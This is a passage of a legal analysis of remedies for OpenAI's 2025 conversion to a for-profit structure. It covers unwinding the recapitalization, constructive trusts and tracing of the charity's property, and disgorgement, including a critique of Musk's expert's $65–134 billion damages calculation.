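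New York law goes further and requires a charity to get a court's approval before it sells substantially all of its assets. In 1999 the Manhattan Eye, Ear and Throat Hospital asked to sell its buildings to a cancer center and a property developer, planning to close the hospital and spend much of the proceeds on clinics in poorer parts of the city. Under the statute, it had to prove that the terms were fair and reasonable and that the sale would promote its purposes. After a 13-day hearing, the judge in *Manhattan Eye, Ear & Throat Hosp. v. Spitzer* (Fried, 1999) found that the hospital had not proved either point.

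The hospital's board had accepted its advisers' view that only the land, not the business, had value. Yet two other hospital groups had offered to keep the hospital open. One of them, Continuum, would have guaranteed its losses for five years and put in up to $15 million. The board's financial adviser, who stood to earn 1 percent of the value of a sale, gave the directors misleading accounts of these offers. Fried concluded that the board had decided to sell first and worked out a new mission afterward. He held that a charity should turn away from its central mission only as a last resort.

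The refusal kept the hospital open, at least for the time being. Lenox Hill, the other group that had offered to keep it open, took it over in March 2000 and ran it at the same address. The developer sued for its expenses under the sale contract, and the dispute was still in court when the same judge wrote *64th Assoc., L.L.C. v Manhattan Eye, Ear, & Throat Hosp* (Fried, 2006). A charity may therefore have to pay a buyer's expenses even when a court stops the deal in time.

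*Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger*, often mentioned alongside these two cases, concerned a deal that had already taken effect. The hospital's lease began in 1971, six years before the ruling, and the charity itself had gone to court to establish that it was valid. The lease ran for 25 years, with options for 20 more, at a guaranteed rent that rose to $1 million a year. The court gave the charity a choice between running a hospital and keeping its assets, or ceasing to run one and losing them to the successor charities named in its articles.

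OpenAI's certificate of incorporation gives its critics weaker support. The judges in Queen of Angels inferred from the corporation's name, its articles and more than 40 years of practice that it existed to run a hospital. OpenAI's stated purpose is "to provide funding for" the research, development and distribution of AI technology. The Foundation can argue that owning shares in an AI company and making grants from the proceeds fits those words, even if it no longer runs a laboratory itself. Its critics would have to rely on the certificate's other provisions, on public benefit, open-sourcing and private gain.

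An injunction could still help stop a future OpenAI deal, such as one in which the Foundation gave up its power to appoint the company's board or agreed to merge the company into another. Delaware's attorney general would have advance notice and time to go to court before the deal closed. She would be in much the same position as Pennsylvania's attorney general in 2002, but could also rely on OpenAI's written commitment.

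### How a judge would unwind the 2025 recapitalization

In his April 2026 notice, Musk asked the court to restore OpenAI to "a bona fide public charity" but did not explain how. A judge who took up the request would have to decide what to do about the shares, the old company's rules and the money that has come in since the conversion.

To reverse the conversion, the company would cancel the ordinary shares it issued in October 2025 and return what each holder gave up for them. That is fairly simple for Microsoft and the Foundation, because the records would show what each held the day before. The Foundation would also lose its warrant, a right to additional shares if the price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Shares that employees and investors have since sold are a bigger problem, because the buyers paid for an unlimited claim on the profit and would end up with a limited one.

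The limits on investors' profits were set by the old company's operating agreement, not by law. OpenAI's first outside investors, in 2019, could earn up to 100 times their money, and later investors agreed to lower multiples. Delaware law lets a corporation convert into a limited liability company, so a judge could order OpenAI to do that and readopt the agreement in force on October 27, 2025. That conversion would normally need board and shareholder votes. The judge could tell the defendants how to vote, but most of the investors were not defendants in Musk's case.

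The money raised in the March 2026 round never bought capped interests that a court could restore. When a court cancels a transaction, each side ordinarily returns what it received, but the company cannot easily return money it has already spent on computing. The judge could turn the investments into loans, which would leave the company with an enormous debt. The judge could also turn them into capped interests, but would then have to choose the cap, and so set the terms of one of the largest private investments ever made.

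Section 5142 makes reversal even harder because it protects people who paid in good faith without actual notice of a trust restriction. Investors in the 2026 round can hardly claim they had never heard of Musk's lawsuit, but they could argue that they knew only of an alleged trust, and that a federal judge had called its existence a toss-up.

A partial unwinding would be more practical. The judge could leave the newer investors alone and restore the profit caps only for defendants who took part in the original exchange, such as Microsoft and Brockman. A corporation can have several classes of shares with different rights, so it could have both capped and uncapped shares. This would avoid most of the refunds, but the company would stay a PBC and many of its owners' profits would still be uncapped.

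### Would unwinding restore a charity?

A complete reversal of the 2025 recapitalization would restore the structure OpenAI had just before it, in which a capped-profit company did nearly all the work and Microsoft had a large claim on the profits, so OpenAI still would not be a charity that does its own research.

The old structure had one clear advantage for the mission. OpenAI had told investors that the company's duty to its mission came before any obligation to make a profit, whereas the PBC has to put the mission first only on safety and security. Unwinding the conversion would restore the broader priority, at least on paper.

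Whether reversing the recapitalization would leave the Foundation richer depends on how successful the company becomes. Suppose, for illustration, that the old caps on all investors' returns totaled $500 billion and that investors were paid first. If the company eventually distributed $400 billion, the Foundation would receive nothing under the old rules, but $104 billion with the 26 percent stake it received in October 2025. If the company distributed $2 trillion, the Foundation would receive $1.5 trillion under the old rules and $520 billion with its stake. The old rules would give the Foundation more only if distributions passed about $676 billion, which is $500 billion divided by 0.74. A judge who reversed the recapitalization to help the charity might therefore make it poorer, unless the company does extraordinarily well.

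To restore the charity of 2015, a court would have to undo the 2025 conversion, the 2019 transfer of staff and technology, and Microsoft's investments of 2019, 2021 and 2023. Only California's attorney general could clearly still challenge all of these. Even then, a judge could return patents, software and model weights to the Foundation but could not make the researchers work there, because courts do not order people to work for a particular employer.

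### What the merger cases prove

Musk cited three antitrust cases as proof that courts unwind completed deals. In each case, the challenger argued that a merger had reduced competition and asked the court to make the buyer sell what it had acquired, a remedy called divestiture.

| Case | Deal closed | Challenger sued | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *California v. American Stores* | June 1988 | September 1988 | In 1990 the Supreme Court held that a state or a private party may seek divestiture. The company then settled and agreed to sell about 160 supermarkets. |
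| *Saint Alphonsus v. St. Luke's* | December 2012 | November 2012 | In January 2014 a judge ordered an Idaho hospital system to give up a group of doctors' practices. The Ninth Circuit upheld the order in 2015. |
| *Steves and Sons v. JELD-WEN* | October 2012 | June 2016 | In 2018 a judge ordered a door manufacturer to sell a factory in Pennsylvania. An appeal court upheld the order in 2021, and the sale closed in January 2025. |

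The cases provide a good answer to one of OpenAI's objections: a judge will consider a regulator's decision not to object as evidence, but that decision does not settle whether the deal was lawful. Regulators had already examined two of the three mergers. The Federal Trade Commission cleared the American Stores deal with conditions, and California sued the next day. The Justice Department looked at JELD-WEN's purchase and took no action, but a customer won a divestiture years later.

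The cases also show that a court can sometimes undo a deal after a year or more. By December 2026 the recapitalization was about 13 months old, roughly the age of the Idaho deal when the judge ordered it undone. But the Idaho judge had refused to block that deal beforehand partly because he thought it could be undone later, so St. Luke's knew from the start that it might have to give up the practices. Buyers of OpenAI's shares in 2026 had no similar warning from a judge.

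The comparison is much weaker for the remedy a court would order. A court can order a company to sell a factory or a chain of supermarkets. The sale restores competition as long as the new owner is independent, and the seller is paid. The 2025 recapitalization changed who has a claim on the profits of a single business, so there are no combined businesses for a court to separate, and a sale to an outside buyer could not undo the change. If a court ordered Microsoft to sell its shares, another investor would hold them and the company's structure would stay the same.

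The Supreme Court also warned in *American Stores* that a private party who waits too long may lose the right to challenge a completed deal, even when the government still could. Musk's notice did not mention this warning. The Court's reasoning would help California's attorney general more than Musk.

### OpenAI's answers

In its April 2026 response, OpenAI argued that the attorneys general had reviewed the deal, Musk had not challenged it in the fall of 2025, Schizer had testified that his concern was with earlier restructurings, and other people had relied on the new structure.

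OpenAI could use Musk's own statements about the attorneys general against him. In his 2024 motion, he told the court that OpenAI did not have their approval and that, "absent such approval," the judge should step in. After the deal closed with neither office objecting, OpenAI said it had met his condition. In March 2026, during a dispute over evidence of the attorneys general's review, Musk's lead trial lawyer told the judge that it had nothing to do with the issues in the case. Three weeks later, Musk asked the court to reverse the deal.

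These are good reasons to refuse Musk, but another claimant would not be responsible for what his lawyers said or for his failure to act in the fall of 2025. Still, that failure missed a better opportunity to intervene. The terms were known and the shares had not yet changed hands, so an injunction would have disturbed far less than unwinding the conversion later.

Schizer's testimony is a reason not to reverse only the 2025 recapitalization. But it is still awkward for OpenAI, because it suggests that the real harm to the charity came earlier and that any reversal should go further back.

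OpenAI's strongest argument against reversal is that other people have relied on the conversion. This argument would apply to any claimant, and it becomes stronger with every new investor, supplier and employee who accepts shares. It shows that reversing the conversion would now hurt people who did nothing wrong, but it does not prove that the conversion was lawful. Judges often respond by leaving the deal in place and ordering payment.

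### Paying the charity instead

Payment was also the usual solution when health charities became businesses. Many nonprofit hospitals and insurers in the United States converted during the 1990s. By 1999, Fried noted, about 20 states had passed or were considering laws to regulate hospital conversions. Regulators typically let a charity become a for-profit if its full value went to a foundation with a related charitable purpose.

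The largest early example, Blue Cross of California, resembles OpenAI in some ways. In 1993 this nonprofit health insurer moved most of its business into a new for-profit company, WellPoint, sold about 20 percent of the shares to the public and kept the rest. It argued that it had not converted, and so owed nothing to charity, because it was still a nonprofit and still controlled WellPoint. State regulators initially accepted this argument but changed their position under pressure from consumer groups and legislators. Blue Cross once offered to give about $100 million. When it completed its conversion in 1996, it had agreed to give about $3.2 billion, which went to two new foundations, the California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation.

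The final sum was about 32 times the early proposal, mainly because regulators stopped treating the payment as a donation and insisted that it cover the charity's whole value. That precedent would help an attorney general who argued that the Foundation received too little in October 2025. It also supports OpenAI's position that a charity can lawfully exchange a business for money or shares at a fair price.

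Health charities could exchange control for money without losing much of their purpose. A foundation with $3.2 billion can pay for clinics and medical care, which is close to what a nonprofit insurer was for. If OpenAI's founding purpose was only to fund AI research for the public's benefit, a rich Foundation can likewise pursue it by spending money. If the purpose included deciding how carefully the most advanced systems are built and when to release them, the Foundation needs control of the company, which a larger payment would not provide.

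## Could a court declare that shares or technology belong to the charity?

A judge who found that the charity had wrongfully lost property could declare that particular shares, patents or software belonged in fairness to the Foundation, and order the holder to return them rather than pay their value. Lawyers call this a constructive trust. The court makes the holder a trustee whose only real duty is to hand the property over. Musk's request that Altman and Brockman surrender their equity to the Foundation would have had much the same effect.

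### What a claimant must prove

Under section 2223 of the California Civil Code, anyone who wrongfully detains a thing is an "involuntary trustee" of it for the owner. Section 2224 covers people who obtain something through a wrongful act, such as deceiving the owner, pressing them unfairly or breaking a trust, and also people who obtain it by accident or mistake. They hold it for whoever would otherwise have had it, unless they have a better right to it. Because the section includes accident and mistake, the holder need not have been dishonest.

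The IT Law Wiki lists three requirements for a constructive trust, drawn from *Communist Party v. 522 Valencia*, a 1995 California appeal. There must be identifiable property, the claimant must have a right to it, and the other party must have wrongfully acquired or kept it. *Constructive trusts can be court imposed to ensure equity* (Jones, 2017) points out that a constructive trust is a remedy, not a ground for suing. The claimant must therefore first win on another claim, such as breach of charitable trust or breach of a director's duty.

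A charity may prefer a constructive trust because it gets any growth in value. Suppose a trustee takes $100,000 from a charity and uses it to buy land that is later worth $300,000. Damages for the loss might come to $100,000, whereas a constructive trust would give the charity the land. Courts give the claimant the growth because the wrongdoer would otherwise keep it.

A constructive trust also puts the claimant ahead of ordinary creditors if the holder cannot pay its debts. If a business has assets of 100 and debts of 400, each ordinary creditor receives a quarter of what it is owed. Property held on constructive trust never fairly belonged to the business, so the claimant takes it before the creditors divide the rest. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Restitution and Unjust Enrichment* (2011) recognizes this priority but generally limits claimants to recovering their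 own loss if taking the property's growth in value would leave innocent creditors unpaid. Bankruptcy courts are also wary of constructive trusts that no judge declared before the bankruptcy. The priority could matter for OpenAI, which had $1.15 trillion of long-term infrastructure commitments according to Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

### Following property into what it became

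Section 55 of the Restatement applies the constructive trust to identifiable property and its "traceable product". Tracing means showing what the original property turned into. Under section 58, property can be traced through changes of form, so if a trustee buys land with a charity's money and then exchanges the land for shares, the charity can claim the shares.

Section 59 covers the harder case, in which a wrongdoer mixes the charity's money with his own. For example, he might put $60 of the charity's money into an account that already holds $40 of his own, then spend $50 on land and waste the other $50. The charity may treat the land as bought with its money, since the wrongdoer cannot insist that he wasted the charity's money and invested his own.

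If he spends the account down to 10 and later deposits 500 from his salary, the charity can claim no more than 10 from the account, because the rest of its money must have gone before the deposit. The deposit does not replace that money unless he meant it to. This is the lowest intermediate balance rule, which the Harvard Law Review's *Unjust Enrichment* (2020) describes among the tracing rules that courts use to sort out Ponzi schemes.

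When records are poor, the burden of proof can decide the case. According to *Chapter 11-11 Equitable Remedies for Recovery of Monetary Funds*, from a legal handbook, the claimant must first trace its funds into specific property. The holder must then prove which part came from its own money. If it cannot, the trust covers all of the property. OpenAI's investors would have little trouble proving their contributions, because they have contracts and bank transfers showing what they paid.

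### A worked example

Suppose a project costs 1,000 to build. Its managers wrongfully use 60 that belongs to a charity, and outside investors supply the other 940. A court could measure the charity's claim in several ways. The table shows the result of each, ignoring interest, if the project is later worth 10,000 and if it is worth only 500.

| Remedy | Basis | Project worth 10,000 | Project worth 500 |
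|---|---|---|---|
| Proportionate share | 60 of 1,000, or 6 percent | 600 | 30 |
| Equitable lien | The original 60 | 60 | 60 |
| The whole, after repaying the investors' 940 | The project itself is the charity's | 9,060 | 0 |
| The whole, with no repayment | The project itself is the charity's | 10,000 | 500 |

An equitable lien works like a mortgage. The owners keep the project, but they must repay the charity's 60, and the project is security for the debt. Courts often choose a lien when somebody has used the claimant's money to improve property the claimant never owned. A lien also protects the charity when the project loses value. If the wrongdoer acted deliberately, the claimant can usually choose the share or the lien, whichever is worth more.

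A claim to the whole could succeed if the charity had owned the invention on which the project was based, and the investors had paid to develop that invention knowing that the managers had no right to use it. Contributing 60 in cash would not be enough.

The 6 percent share assumes that early and late contributors bought into the project at the same price. Suppose instead that the charity put in its 60 first, and that this money had produced something worth 300 by the time the investors added 940. The charity would then have a claim to 300 out of 1,240, or about 24 percent, worth roughly 2,400 when the project reached 10,000.

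For OpenAI, the choice between those methods would matter a great deal. Musk donated $38 million, which is about 0.3 percent of a pool made up of his donations and Microsoft's $13 billion. At the company's March 2026 valuation, 0.3 percent is worth about $2.5 billion. Adding the $122 billion raised that month to the pool cuts his share to less than 0.03 percent, or about $240 million, and counting other investors would reduce it further. The Foundation already has shares worth around $200 billion, so a claimant who wanted to add much to that would have to base the claim on what the charity had built by 2019 rather than on Musk's donations.

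### How OpenAI spent Musk's donations

Musk's donations mostly paid for things that leave little to trace. About $12.7 million covered rent on OpenAI's offices from September 2016 to September 2020, according to the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, and he gave $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017. Courthouse News reported that his money manager, Jared Birchall, testified that a lot of the money went to computing.

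OpenAI called Louis Dudney, a forensic accountant, on the last day of testimony about liability. He had traced the donations and concluded that the charity used all of them for its mission, according to Local News Matters. AIChief's *Louis Dudney, a forensic accountant, delivered the granular, yet crucial, testimony*, a digest of reporting by The Verge, said that the expenses included salaries and computing, and that Musk's side cross-examined Dudney about how he treated donations that had been mixed with other money. OpenAI and Microsoft argued that all the money had been spent before August 2021, the cut-off for Musk's trust claim. This is plausible because Musk made his last payment in September 2020.

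The evidence is a good answer to a claim for the cash, but a weaker one to a claim for what the cash bought. OpenAI told reporters that it spent the $38 million "exactly as intended and in service of the mission", according to Axios' *Elon gets his day in trial against OpenAI* (2026). But if a donor gives a hospital money for a scanner and the hospital buys one, the hospital still owns the scanner after spending the gift. Likewise, the spending on salaries and computing produced research, which the charity owned until 2019.

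### Research, staff and the OpenAI name

In 2019 the charity moved "substantially all" of its intellectual property, and all of its employees, to the for-profit arm. If the Foundation or California's attorney general brought a claim over that transfer, they would not have to trace Musk's donations through OpenAI's bank accounts, because the claim would start from the research itself.

The employees were never the charity's property, so a court could not declare that they belonged to it. The OpenAI name would be much easier to recover because a trademark keeps its identity however much a business changes. If the charity owned the name and gave it up wrongfully, a judge could order its return. The company would then need a license from the Foundation or a new name.

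A judge could also identify patents, code and model weights that existed in March 2019, but they are probably worth little today. OpenAI had published much of its early research, which left competitors free to use the ideas, and its early models are long obsolete. The valuable technology came afterward, and outside money paid for most of it. OpenAI told California's attorney general in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025) that GPT-3, released in 2020, took more than 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, released two years earlier.

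Tracing follows property through exchanges, so the Foundation would have to show more than that the charity's research helped to produce the later models. OpenAI trained GPT-3 as a new model using lessons from GPT-1; it did not exchange one for the other. The Foundation would have a better claim to code, data or secret methods that engineers had carried directly into later systems, though even then a judge might prefer to grant a lien or a share rather than hand over the whole model.

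OpenAI also denies that the 2019 transfer was wrongful. According to its letter, the charity kept the right to profits above the caps and received a capped stake equal to the fair market value of what it gave up, based on an independent valuation its board requested. If so, tracing leads to the shares the Foundation already holds, because the charity exchanged its research for a stake in the for-profit arm, and that stake became those shares.

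Experts disagreed at the trial about whether the nonprofit had been treated fairly in its dealings with its for-profit arm and Microsoft. Schizer, Musk's expert, thought it had not. OpenAI's expert, John Coates of Harvard Law School, replied that some of Schizer's opinions lacked quantitative analysis, Local News Matters reported. The jury did not need to choose between them. Valuing the nonprofit's stake in 2019 would have been difficult, since investors' profits had to pass $250 billion before the nonprofit received anything above the caps.

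Even if the price was too low, a judge would have to give the company credit for what it had paid. Suppose the Foundation has 23 percent of the company today, but a fair exchange would have left it with 30 percent. The constructive trust would cover the missing 7 percent, worth about $60 billion at the March 2026 valuation.

Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, anticipated the point about the Foundation's wealth in his closing argument. He told the jury that a bank robber can't defend himself by pointing to the money he left behind, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. This is a fair response to anyone who says that such a rich charity cannot have lost anything. But the analogy doesn't fully fit, because the Foundation received its shares partly in return for its technology, while a robber gives the bank nothing in return.

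### Could investors keep what they bought?

Under section 66 of the Restatement, someone who pays for property without notice of another person's claim to it keeps the property. The claimant can then pursue only what the seller received. A buyer usually has notice if they knew facts that would have led a reasonable buyer to ask questions. This is a lower standard than section 5142's "actual notice".

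The company could hardly use this defense for the technology it received in 2019, because the same people controlled both the company and the charity. Brockman would have trouble using it for his shares. In notes from November 2017, he wrote that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit" from Musk by converting it without him. OpenAI could fairly reply that he was rejecting that plan and that the structure it adopted in 2019 left the charity in control, but he could not claim that he was unaware of the charity's interests.

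Microsoft is a closer case, because Gonzalez Rogers ruled in January 2026 that a jury could infer that it actually knew of the alleged breach. Part of the evidence was a March 2018 email by Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. After Altman described plans for a commercial venture, Scott wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew, and wrote that he could not imagine they had funded an open effort so that it could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back". The evidence also included notes of an executives' meeting in October 2020, which record a wish not "to get caught up in something".

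Microsoft answered that it had investigated before investing and found no agreement with Musk that prevented the investment. OpenAI's entities promised in the 2019, 2021 and 2023 deals that they were not breaking any obligation to a third party. Those promises help Microsoft, since a buyer who asks the right question and gets a credible answer is usually protected. They help less if the deals conflicted with the charity's own stated purpose, which Microsoft knew about from the start.

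Other investors received prominent warnings. OpenAI wrote in its 2019 announcement of the capped-profit company that its paperwork for employees and investors began with warnings in big purple boxes. They all signed agreements that the company's obligation to OpenAI's charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". The front page of OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), which governs another entity in the group, warned that the mission took precedence over profit and that the business might never make a profit. ProMarket noted that investors were told to view their contributions "in the spirit of a donation".

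These warnings probably did not give investors notice of a wrong, because they described the charity's priority and did not say that anyone had taken its property for too little. An investor who read them in 2019 might reasonably have felt reassured that the charity had protected itself.

The warnings matter more for the 2025 recapitalization. Investors who had signed them knew that their profits were capped and that the mission came first, so they also knew what the Foundation was giving up when they received ordinary shares. Some had pressed for the change. According to The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders*, investors put in $6.6 billion in late 2024 on terms that would turn the money into debt unless OpenAI restructured.

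Those investors would reply that they gave up a right to repayment for their shares, which counts as payment, and that two attorneys general reviewed the deal without objecting. A claimant would struggle to show that the investors should have seen a wrong that the attorneys general did not. The buyers in the March 2026 round, including Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, are further removed from that deal, since they paid the company for new shares. If the company later lists its shares, it will be almost impossible to recover them from people who buy on an exchange.

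However, the defense protects only what the buyer bought. An investor with a good defense would keep its shares, but the company could still lose technology it held on constructive trust, which would make the shares worth less. A judge would consider that loss in value when choosing between a trust over the technology and a lien.

### The South Dakota hospitals

The closest case on charities involved much less money. Banner Health System, an Arizona nonprofit, had acquired seven hospitals and nursing homes in small South Dakota towns through donations and mergers between nonprofits. Local people had paid much of the cost of these facilities. Residents of Gregory, for example, gave $400,000 for a hospital in 1975. Banner sold all seven and planned to spend the proceeds on its facilities in other states. When the state's attorney general objected, Banner sued, arguing that only nonprofit corporation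 law applied. The federal court asked South Dakota's supreme court whether a trust could exist without an express agreement.

In *Banner Health System v. Long*, Justice Sabers (2003) wrote that a judge could impose a trust on Banner's assets if the attorney general proved that Banner had been unjustly enriched at the local communities' expense or had breached a fiduciary duty. He refused to hold that a trust arises automatically whenever donors give for a purpose narrower than the corporation's own. A trust might also follow from changes to the articles of incorporation. One of Banner's predecessors had deleted a clause that would have left its assets to the local communities if it dissolved, and Sabers held that the deletion could not defeat existing rights in property that donors had already given. Any trust that had bound Banner's predecessors would also bind Banner.

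The ruling answered a question of law on assumed facts, so it did not impose a trust on anything. Banner later settled three lawsuits for a total value of almost $3 million, according to the South Dakota Attorney General's *Attorney General Larry Long and Banner Health Reach Settlement Agreement*. Courts in other states have differed. Kansas's supreme court applied nonprofit corporation law, not trust law, to a charity that ran a hospital. California law is more favorable to claimants than South Dakota law because of the rule applied in the Queen of Angels case. Sabers quoted an earlier statement of that rule from *Pacific Home v. Los Angeles County*, a 1953 tax case. Under that statement, the donors need not have said anything about a purpose.

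Sabers's reasoning would help the Foundation against the company, which took over the charity's technology knowing where it came from. But Banner's predecessors mostly received the facilities as gifts, while the for-profit arm gave the charity a stake in return for the technology. South Dakota's attorney general also pursued the sale proceeds and did not try to take the hospitals back from their buyers. At OpenAI, the equivalent of those proceeds is the shares the Foundation already owns.

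### More shares, or control of the research?

Even a large transfer of shares might leave the Foundation with a minority. Brockman's $30 billion stake would add about 3.5 percentage points to its holding. Based on ownership in October 2025, the Foundation would have needed nearly all of Microsoft's shares to reach a majority. After the March 2026 funding round, even those might not be enough.

A majority of the shares would change less than it would at most companies, because the Foundation already appoints the board. Extra shares would mainly bring it money. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation has conventional equity that rises in proportion with the company's value, so a larger holding would also mean a larger loss if a delay for safety testing lowered that value.

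Owning the technology would give the Foundation a different kind of power. It could decide who used a model and on what terms, and could make safety tests a condition of a license. It already has some of this power. Under the California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025), the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees how the company develops and deploys models.

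The Foundation lacks the researchers and the vast computing power it would need to build advanced systems itself. Molo told the jury that the Foundation had hired employees only a month before the trial and that its main work was making grants. It would more likely license the technology back to the company. Its board, which largely overlapped with the company's at the time of the trial, would set the conditions.

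## How much could investors and executives be made to hand back?

If a judge could not tie particular shares or technology to the charity, the judge could still order the people who profited from a breach to hand over their profit in money, a remedy called disgorgement. Musk asked for it in both of his notices to the court, and in January 2026 he sought up to $134 billion. The trial ended before the judge ruled on that amount, but the filings and testimony give a fair idea of which parts of it could survive in another case.

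### How courts measure the profit

Seventeen days after the verdict in Musk's case, the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously confirmed in *Sripetch v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026) that a claimant can win disgorgement without proving financial loss. Ongkaruck Sripetch, who had run a series of penny-stock frauds, objected to giving up more than $4.1 million, arguing that the government had no evidence that investors had lost money.

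Justice Gorsuch's opinion drew on older property disputes. In Kentucky, a man ran tours of a cave that lay partly under his neighbor's land. The neighbor had no way into the cave and lost nothing, but in 1936 a court awarded him a third of the profits. In a 1915 California case, tenants had permission to plow beet tops into the soil as fertilizer. They sold the tops as cattle feed instead, and had to hand the proceeds to the landowner. The second case resembles the allegation by OpenAI's critics that people who held property for one purpose made money by using it for another.

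The rule would help anyone suing over OpenAI. The Foundation has shares worth around $200 billion, so a claimant might struggle to prove that the Foundation is poorer than it would otherwise have been. A claimant seeking disgorgement can rely on what Microsoft or Brockman gained instead of proving that loss.

But Gorsuch also repeated limits from *Liu v. SEC* (2020). Courts take net profit, not revenue, and the money should go to the victims. The gain must also result from the wrong. Section 51 of the Restatement of restitution similarly aims to remove the profit from wrongdoing without imposing a penalty. The claimant needs enough evidence for a reasonable approximation of the gain, and the defendant bears the risk of any remaining uncertainty. A California appeal court divided the burden the same way in *Meister v. Mensinger* (2014), a shareholders' dispute.

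Under Section 51, a fiduciary who breaks a duty must give up all the profit even if they acted in good faith, whereas someone who owes the victim no special loyalty must do so only if they knew they were doing wrong. A charity cannot watch its directors from day to day, so the law tries to remove the temptation. In a 2005 English appeal, a man who had lied to his partners about his contribution to a hotel purchase had to give up his entire profit, even though they would still have gone ahead, on better terms, if they had known the truth. On that reasoning, it would not help Altman or Brockman to show that the charity would have agreed to some kind of for-profit arm anyway. American judges, however, have more room than English ones to adjust the amount for fairness.

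Wrongdoers can usually deduct money they spent on the business that produced the profit, but they ordinarily get no credit for their own work. Suppose a charity's director takes its invention, spends $2 million of his own money and a year of his time developing it, and sells it for $10 million. He would normally owe $8 million, unless the judge decided it was fair to pay him for the year.

### When a federal court would refuse

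A federal court might never get to the calculation if ordinary damages would be adequate. In *Sonner v. Premier Nutrition* (2020), a consumer sued the maker of a drink marketed as good for the joints. Less than two months before trial, she dropped her claim for damages and asked the judge to award $32 million in restitution, so that no jury would hear the case. The Ninth Circuit held that a federal court cannot award equitable restitution under California law unless the claimant lacks an adequate legal remedy, and that she had not shown damages would be inadequate.

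According to OpenAI's April response, Musk argued before trial that compensatory damages would not make up for the unauthorized use of his donations. This is a reasonable answer to *Sonner*. A consumer who overpays for a drink can get the price back as damages, but damages based on a charity's loss could leave disloyal directors with most of what they made. Courts also developed trustees' duty to account for their profits as part of equity, because ordinary damages did not deal with it. OpenAI could reply that section 5142 expressly provides for damages, and that if the charity received too little for its technology in 2019, paying it the shortfall would repair the harm.

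Disgorgement may also not always be an equitable remedy. Justice Thomas wrote separately in *Sripetch* that Congress had made disgorgement in securities cases a legal remedy, which would give defendants a right to a jury. If a court treated a claim against OpenAI's executives the same way, *Sonner* would not apply, but a jury might set the amount. California's attorney general could avoid *Sonner* by suing in state court.

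### Wazzan's calculation

Musk hired C. Paul Wazzan, an economist at Berkeley Research Group, to calculate the gains. Wazzan's method for OpenAI had three steps, which amount to a single multiplication:

Amount owed = value of the for-profit business × the nonprofit's share of it × the part of the nonprofit's value credited to Musk

Musk's expert credited him with 50 to 75 percent of the nonprofit's value, according to OpenAI's *Defendants' Reply in Support of Motion to Exclude Opinions 3 Through 6* (2026). At the company's October 2025 value of about $500 billion, half of the nonprofit's 26.2 percent share comes to about $65.5 billion.

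That matches the bottom of the range for OpenAI in Musk's January notice. *The Trial of the Century* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) gives that range as $65.50 billion to $109.43 billion. The same inputs with a credit of 75 percent produce only $98.25 billion, so Wazzan must have used a higher value for the nonprofit's interest to reach the top of the range, about $146 billion instead of $131 billion.

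For Microsoft, the notice gave a range of $13.30 billion to $25.06 billion. Wazzan again multiplied by the nonprofit's share and the part credited to Musk, but started from Microsoft's gains. If he put the nonprofit's share at 26.2 percent throughout, he must have estimated those gains at between $102 billion and $128 billion. Adding Microsoft's range to OpenAI's gives the total of $79 billion to $134 billion that Bloomberg Law's *Musk Seeks Up to $134 Billion Damages From OpenAI, Microsoft* (2026) reported.

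The result is very sensitive to the inputs. The table starts with Wazzan's lowest figure for OpenAI and changes one input at a time.

| Input changed | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | $500 billion × 26.2% × 50% | $65.5 billion |
| Value of the company in March 2026 | $852 billion × 26.2% × 50% | $111.6 billion |
| Nonprofit's share after the March 2026 round | $500 billion × 22% × 50% | $55 billion |
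| Musk credited with 10 percent | $500 billion × 26.2% × 10% | $13.1 billion |

The second row overstates the increase, because new investors supplied $122 billion of the $852 billion and their purchase reduced the nonprofit's share. Adjusted for both changes, Musk's claim would be about $96 billion. It would still have grown by about $30 billion in five months, although his direct donations had stopped in 2017.

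Musk compared himself to an early investor in a startup, whose gains can be many orders of magnitude greater than the original investment, according to Business Recorder's *Musk seeks up to $134 billion from OpenAI, Microsoft in 'wrongful gains'* (2026). The lowest figure for OpenAI would have returned more than 1,700 times his $38 million. An investor, however, negotiates for a share of the profit and in exchange accepts the risk of getting nothing. Musk negotiated over shares in 2017, but the deal fell through.

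### Did Musk create half of OpenAI's value?

The formula's result depends almost entirely on the 50 to 75 percent range. Wazzan based the range on Musk's share of the money OpenAI received before he left in 2018, the stake proposed for him in a 2017 ownership table, his stake in xAI, and contributions other than money, such as recruiting. He did not say how much weight each had. Defense lawyers asked at his deposition how much of the range came from the donations, and he answered, "All of it." When they asked whether that left nothing for the other contributions, he said, "All of it is attributed to all of it."

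The defendants objected to nearly every part of this. Wazzan had listed Musk's stakes in five companies but used only the largest, in xAI. He had not calculated percentages for Altman, Brockman or Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder who led much of the early research. He credited Musk with recruiting the researcher Durk Kingma, but did not know who Kingma was. He also admitted that the final step of his method was not in any textbook.

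The objection to the 2017 table is particularly strong because its percentages were for a proposed for-profit company and assumed that Musk would put in $100 million and take on a much larger role. He did neither. The table is therefore better evidence of what the founders might have offered for a future investment than of what his past donations were worth. Co-founders' willingness to discuss a large stake for him is still relevant, and his money and reputation clearly mattered at the start. But these facts do not justify any particular percentage, and a difference of ten points changes the award by about $13 billion.

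OpenAI reminded Judge Gonzalez Rogers that in 2022, in a case against Apple, she had excluded an expert for choosing convenient data. Capacity (2026) reported that at a hearing on March 13, she suggested Wazzan's figures might be "numbers out of the air". "Do I find it convincing? Not really," she said.

The judge let Wazzan testify anyway. In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, March 25, 2026), she wrote that she had to decide whether his method was unreliable, not whether she agreed with his answer. Wazzan had explained why he considered each factor, the facts were unusual, and startups are hard to value. She held that the complaint about convenient choices was a reason to give his evidence less weight, not to exclude it. A damages expert may also assume that the defendants are liable and leave others to prove that the wrong caused the gain.

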